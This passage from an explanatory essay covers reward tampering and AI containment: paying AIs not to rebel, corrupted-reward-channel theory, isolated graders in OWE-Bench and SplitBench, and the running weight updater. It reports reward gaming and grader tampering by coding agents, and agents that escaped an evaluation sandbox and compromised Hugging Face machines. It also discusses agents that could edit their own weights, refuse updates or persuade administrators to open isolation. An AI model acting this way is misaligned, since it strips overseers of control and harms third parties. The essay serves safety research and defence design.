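The table assumes that the AI trusts the developers completely. If it thinks there is only a 95 percent chance that they will pay, outbidding a rebellion with a 90 percent chance of success costs $294 instead of $230. Once the rebellion's chance of success reaches 95 percent, no payment is large enough, because the utility of money has reached its limit. A 3 percent doubt exposed the same weakness in Bostrom's tokens. Forethought, the research organization that published Thornley and MacAskill's work, accepts that the approach won't hold back AIs that are nearly certain to succeed. One reader objected that the approach would remove the warning that a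 failed rebellion gives. The reply was that developers could pay an AI to reveal evidence of its misalignment, which would serve as a warning without the damage.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to train this attitude into four language models. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, gave it to a frozen copy of each model, and trained the original, which did not see the description, to respond as the copy did. They then offered the models hypothetical gambles. In one, the safer option was an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14 percent chance of losing $70,000. The riskier option, which represented rebellion, was a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22 percent chance of the same loss.

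The training made the models considerably more risk-averse, but the results varied by model. On tests that presented the decision in an unfamiliar form, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose as intended 90 and 95 percent of the time, while versions trained directly on the original question format did so between 46 and 57 percent of the time. For the two Gemma models, training on the original format worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

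None of the models had a real chance to seize anything, so the results concern stated choices about imaginary money. All four also became more inclined toward immediate rewards, which wouldn't discourage a model from taking a reward already within its reach.

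## Keeping the reward hardware out of the agent's reach

Penalizing an agent for each press, or rewarding it with secret keys, works only if some component stays out of the agent's control. A designer can try to keep the whole reward path out of its control, so that the agent can't tamper with its reward even if it would gain from it.

### Eurisko's protected code

This defence is at least as old as Eurisko, Lenat's program in which one rule forged its own record. In the LessWrong discussion about the taped-down button, a participant had heard that Eurisko's maintainer eventually walled off the reward function from self-modification. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, tells much the same story. By his account the rule, H59, put its own name down as one of the discoverers of every promising new conjecture. (In Yampolskiy's retelling, it attached itself to highly rated rules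 instead.)

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This code presumably contained the scoring, though his description of the fix doesn't say so.

Eurisko was a weak test of protected memory. Lenat had wanted the program to improve its own control code, but its changes there always caused bugs. Another of its rules was that all machine-written rules were terrible and should be deleted, and Eurisko happened to delete that rule among the first. Protected memory may well stop a program that tampers by accident, but that is little evidence that it would stop an agent that looks for a way around it. The forum participant added that a sufficiently smart AI could presumably find one.

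### Why more reward can't expose a broken channel

If a wall fails, the rewards themselves may not reveal it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents whose observed reward can differ from the true reward, meaning the one the designer intended. They write the relation as

observed reward in state s = Cₛ(true reward in state s)

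A state is a situation the agent can be in, and C is a corruption function that can act differently in each state. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. C turns every true reward into a 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in states where the sensor works.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best policy for its world would get. It proves that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy's worst-case regret is less than half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

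The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Suppose the office robot observes a reward of 1 when it bridges the contacts and 0.6 when it cleans. Perhaps both numbers are true. But perhaps the true rewards are 0 and 0.4, and the channel reports each of them as 1 minus its real value. The robot observes the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Over 100 steps, its true rewards are:

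| Behaviour | If the channel is accurate | In the mirror world |
|---|---|---|
| Always bridges the contacts | 100 | 0 |
| Always cleans | 60 | 40 |
| Spends half its steps on each | 80 | 20 |

Every row adds up to 100, so whatever the robot gains in one world it loses in the other. Committing to either activity risks a regret of 40. Splitting its time reduces the worst-case regret to 20, which is the lowest possible. More experience doesn't help, because the robot observes the same things in both worlds.

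Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising. If corruption can take any form, the observed reward has no connection to the true one, so a designer has to assume something about how the channel can fail.

Assuming that corruption is rare doesn't guarantee low regret. In some sets of worlds with at most two corrupt states, both an ordinary reward maximizer and an agent that uses reward only as evidence about the true reward can suffer almost the greatest possible regret. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the long-run regret is 0.99 per step. Designers can therefore expect only limited protection from treating reward as evidence. For example, if the only evidence about a shower comes from a sensor in the shower, the agent has nothing to check that sensor against.

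### Evidence from somewhere else

The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if each state meets one of two conditions:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from at least one place that is known to be safe from corruption.
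- The agent can observe it from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places that could be corrupt.

The second condition works by majority vote. If at most one place is corrupt, three observations are enough, because at least two of them are correct and must agree. If two could be corrupt, the agent needs five.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets these conditions only if there is no corruption, since each state's reward is visible only from that state. Watching a supervisor act is somewhat better, but mainly provides information about states the agent could soon reach. Everitt and colleagues have more confidence in careful human evaluations that the agent receives back in the lab, and in stories that describe what people value, because an agent can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere.

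Choosing q is the difficult part when the agent can tamper with its reward. The model assumes that the corrupt places are fixed in advance, so the agent can only visit or avoid them, but a real agent might create new ones. If it can reach two of its three observers, it can make the majority vote return the wrong answer. Observers that share a power supply, a network or a gullible supervisor may also count as only one. Voting also doesn't correct a mistake that every human evaluator makes.

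Where richer evidence isn't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent pick at random among the many states with high observed reward instead of going to the one with the highest. Its average regret is then at most about 0.06 per step if high-reward states are plentiful, the agent can stay in any state it chooses, and at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt. If a quarter of the states are corrupt, the bound rises to 0.75. Random selection therefore protects against an occasional faulty sensor much better than against an agent with many ways to tamper.

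### Can a language model use the evidence?

The theorem shows that independent evidence can be enough, but not that a particular agent will draw the right conclusion from it. Nik Khah tested whether language models do in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (September 2026).

In the test, a model reads the history of a simple game. In each round, one of two options earns a point and the other earns nothing, and a reporter announces the result. The reports are accurate for the first four rounds. After that, the options may swap values, the reporter may start announcing the opposite of every result, both may happen, or neither may. If the reports suddenly reverse, a swap and a lying reporter explain the reversal equally well.

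Nik Khah then added one verified record, which gave the real result of a single later round. Suppose round 5 really paid 0 and the reporter had said 0. The reporter told the truth in that round, and since a reporter that starts lying never stops, it must be honest. The model had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. Nik Khah used 64 versions of the game, each in four wordings, and three models could read the task well enough to count. They judged the reporter correctly at these rates:

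| Situation | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter, nothing changed | 84.4% | 61.7% | 74.2% |
| Honest reporter, payouts swapped | 75.8% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Lying reporter, payouts unchanged | 93.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Lying reporter, payouts swapped | 93.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models almost always identified a liar, but Qwen 72B called an honest reporter a liar 38 percent of the time when nothing had changed. It could read these prompts, since it was always right when they stated the answer. The figures for swapped payouts are less reliable because Qwen 72B and Llama got only 89 and 74 percent right, respectively, even when the prompts stated the answer. Some of their errors there may therefore come from misreading.

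Irrelevant details also affected whether the models cleared an honest reporter. The Qwen models did worse when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5, and Llama did worse when the later of the two answer letters meant "honest". Reminding the models that payouts swap about as often as reporters lie made almost no difference.

A correct verdict often had no effect on what the models chose. In a separate prompt, the models had to identify which of two new options gave a reward. When the Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, they still accepted its report about the new options more than 80 percent of the time. Llama did better, but it used its own verdict in fewer than half the cases.

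These are older models, and one that could reason in writing might do much better. Still, the study is a reason not to rely on the agent to check its own reward channel. An agent that wrongly concluded that an accurate channel was misreporting, and acted on that conclusion, would start doing the opposite of what its rewards indicate. In this game the designer doesn't need to take that risk, because a program of a few lines, running on a machine the agent can't access, could compare the record with the report without error.

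### Graders that keep their own copy

Developers of tests for coding agents increasingly keep their graders out of the agent's reach. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with 4 to 18 hours for each. When an agent submits its work, the system freezes only the files the task asked for. An isolated checker with no network connection then scores them, using its own clean copy of the checking code. Software that the agent installed while working doesn't carry over to the checker.

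Each model attempted each task eight times, for a total of 2,912 trials. Language models reviewed every trial for attempts to get a score without doing the intended engineering, and people checked each case included in the count. The reviews found an attempt in 38 trials, or 1.3 percent. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the agents could alter only files that the checker didn't use. Attempts to recover hidden answers also failed.

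Eight attempts did earn something, and Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero. Some agents had exploited the task itself, for example by submitting programs that returned stored copies of the public examples, though these programs earned little. Separation doesn't prevent this kind of reward gaming, because the grader works as its designers built it.

The 1.3 percent is also an average over very different models. Gemini 4 Argon made an attempt in 5.3 percent of its trials, accounting for 11 of the 38 attempts. The count includes only attempts detected in review.

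A clean copy of the checking code leaves one weakness. Grading a program usually requires running it, and a running program can interfere with its surroundings. Earlier arrangements moved the agent's work into a new sandbox but still computed the verdict there. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) applies privilege separation, a standard rule of computer security that gives each component only the access it needs.

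SplitBench separates running the agent's work from grading it. Suppose a program should return 12 for a certain input. A trusted grader sends the input to the test environment, receives the program's output and compares it with 12 outside that environment, so the expected answer never enters it. Even if the agent's code takes over the whole test environment, it controls only the output sent back, and that output still has to be correct. Only the hidden test data and a random number for each run have to stay secret, so the rest of the grading code can be public.

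Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 per task. The new graders agreed with the old ones on 98.7 percent of attempts. They then had agents attack the converted tasks with full knowledge of the grading code but not of the answers. SplitBench rejected 75 percent of the completed attacks. Most of the others succeeded because the original tests were weak, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself.

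The trusted side can't be completely cut off, because it has to read what the other side sends. In one of the conversions, the grader relied on a number that the agent's program reported, and an extreme value could have exhausted the grader machine's memory. Houlamy and colleagues found this flaw themselves, but it shows that even a very narrow connection needs careful handling.

Hidden answers are harder to protect in training than in a benchmark. The designer of a benchmark can withhold scores from the agent, but in training the scores have to become rewards, and each reward reveals something about the answer. If a question has only two possible answers, one reward reveals which is correct. An agent that takes the same test many times could therefore learn the answer without ever seeing it, unless the designer keeps changing the test.

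### When the agents left the test environment

An incident in July 2026 shows that isolation can fail. According to Houlamy and colleagues, OpenAI was running agents through internal cybersecurity evaluations when the agents bypassed the network controls. They then compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while searching for material related to their tasks. They got out through a service they were allowed to use, which agents had earlier used to pass notes between runs that were supposed to be separate.

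An agent that finds the expected answers can earn a reward without doing the work, though searching for such material is not the same as trying to change a reward. These agents reached another company's machines during their search.

The clean grader in OWE-Bench protects the verdict but would not by itself keep an agent inside its sandbox. To do that, Cole and colleagues disabled all network access except for searching and reading a stored snapshot of the web. Many useful tasks need more network access than this. Houlamy and colleagues conclude that none of the frameworks they compared, including their own, fully prevents an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to reach.

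### What a boundary has to let through

Strengthening the isolation after each such failure can't remove the two connections that training requires. The agent's work has to reach whatever judges it, and the judgment has to change the agent. Without the second connection, the score would be recorded but wouldn't train anything.

Both connections run through equipment that a sufficiently capable agent might reach. SplitBench assumes that the isolation mechanism, the benchmark's authors and its own trusted components are all reliable. Those are sensible assumptions for grading today's coding agents, but a far more capable agent might find an unknown flaw in the isolation or persuade an administrator to open it.

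Repetition also makes a successful cheat more likely. Suppose that an agent attempts its tasks a million times during training and tries to cheat in 1.3 percent of those attempts, as often as the models in OWE-Bench did. If only one in 10,000 of the resulting 13,000 attempts to cheat gets through to the reward, the chance of at least one success is still about 73 percent. In training, that success strengthens whatever behaviour produced it, so the next attempt may come sooner, whereas one forged score in a benchmark is only a small error in an average.

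How much weight this deserves depends on the agent. The commenter who made the 2013 claim thought it was "magical" thinking to expect a network to hack into its teacher while it was still being taught, since being on a computer doesn't give it superpowers. That was a fair point about a weak learner, but the Hugging Face incident makes it harder to apply to current systems. Byrnes recommends security measures that keep an agent away from its source code and reward channel, but he expects them to stop working before superintelligence.

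### Where the weight-updating process runs

The last component a designer can move is the updater, the program that uses rewards to change the agent's weights. It could run on the office robot's own chip. In the cloud arrangement for coding agents, it runs on other machines, which receive a record of each attempt and produce the weights for a later version of the agent.

| | Updater on separate machines | Updater inside the agent |
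|---|---|---|
| When does a reward change the agent? | When the next version starts | While the agent is running |
| What stands between the agent and the updater? | The sandbox, the network and the security of the training machines | Protected memory or a locked part of the casing |
| What can the agent influence without breaking through? | The record of its behaviour and the people who judge it | The same, along with the updater's power supply and physical surroundings |

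An updater inside the agent has the weakness that Lenat ran into. The rewards, any stored total, the clock and the weights are all on the agent's own hardware, so a single flaw in the memory protection could expose them all. If the agent scores plans by a stored total, the instantaneous solution is easiest to carry out in this design. A designer can reduce the risk by giving the updater its own chip and letting the rest of the robot read the weights but not write to them. That would stop a robot that can act only through software, but one with hands could still open its casing and reach the chip.

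With a separate updater, the running agent has no accumulator it can overwrite. To forge the final number, it would have to break into the training machines, and doing so would change only a later version of the agent. An agent that cares only about its own rewards in the current run would gain nothing from that, but one that cares about what later versions do might have a strong reason to try.

The delay also gives people time to inspect the record and discard a suspicious attempt before it affects any weights. But the record comes from the agent's own behaviour, so an agent that knew how the updater worked could choose its actions to produce the update it wanted, without touching any protected machine.

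Even a perfectly secure updater doesn't protect the finished weights, because the machine that runs the agent must hold a copy of them. If the agent takes control of that machine, it can edit its copy or refuse the next one. The designer can reduce this risk by making the weights read-only during a run, installing changes only while the agent is off, and reloading a clean copy before every task. Reloading removes any edits the agent has made to itself, unless it has already started a copy elsewhere. An agent that keeps learning as it works can't have the same protection, because its weights must be writable while it runs.
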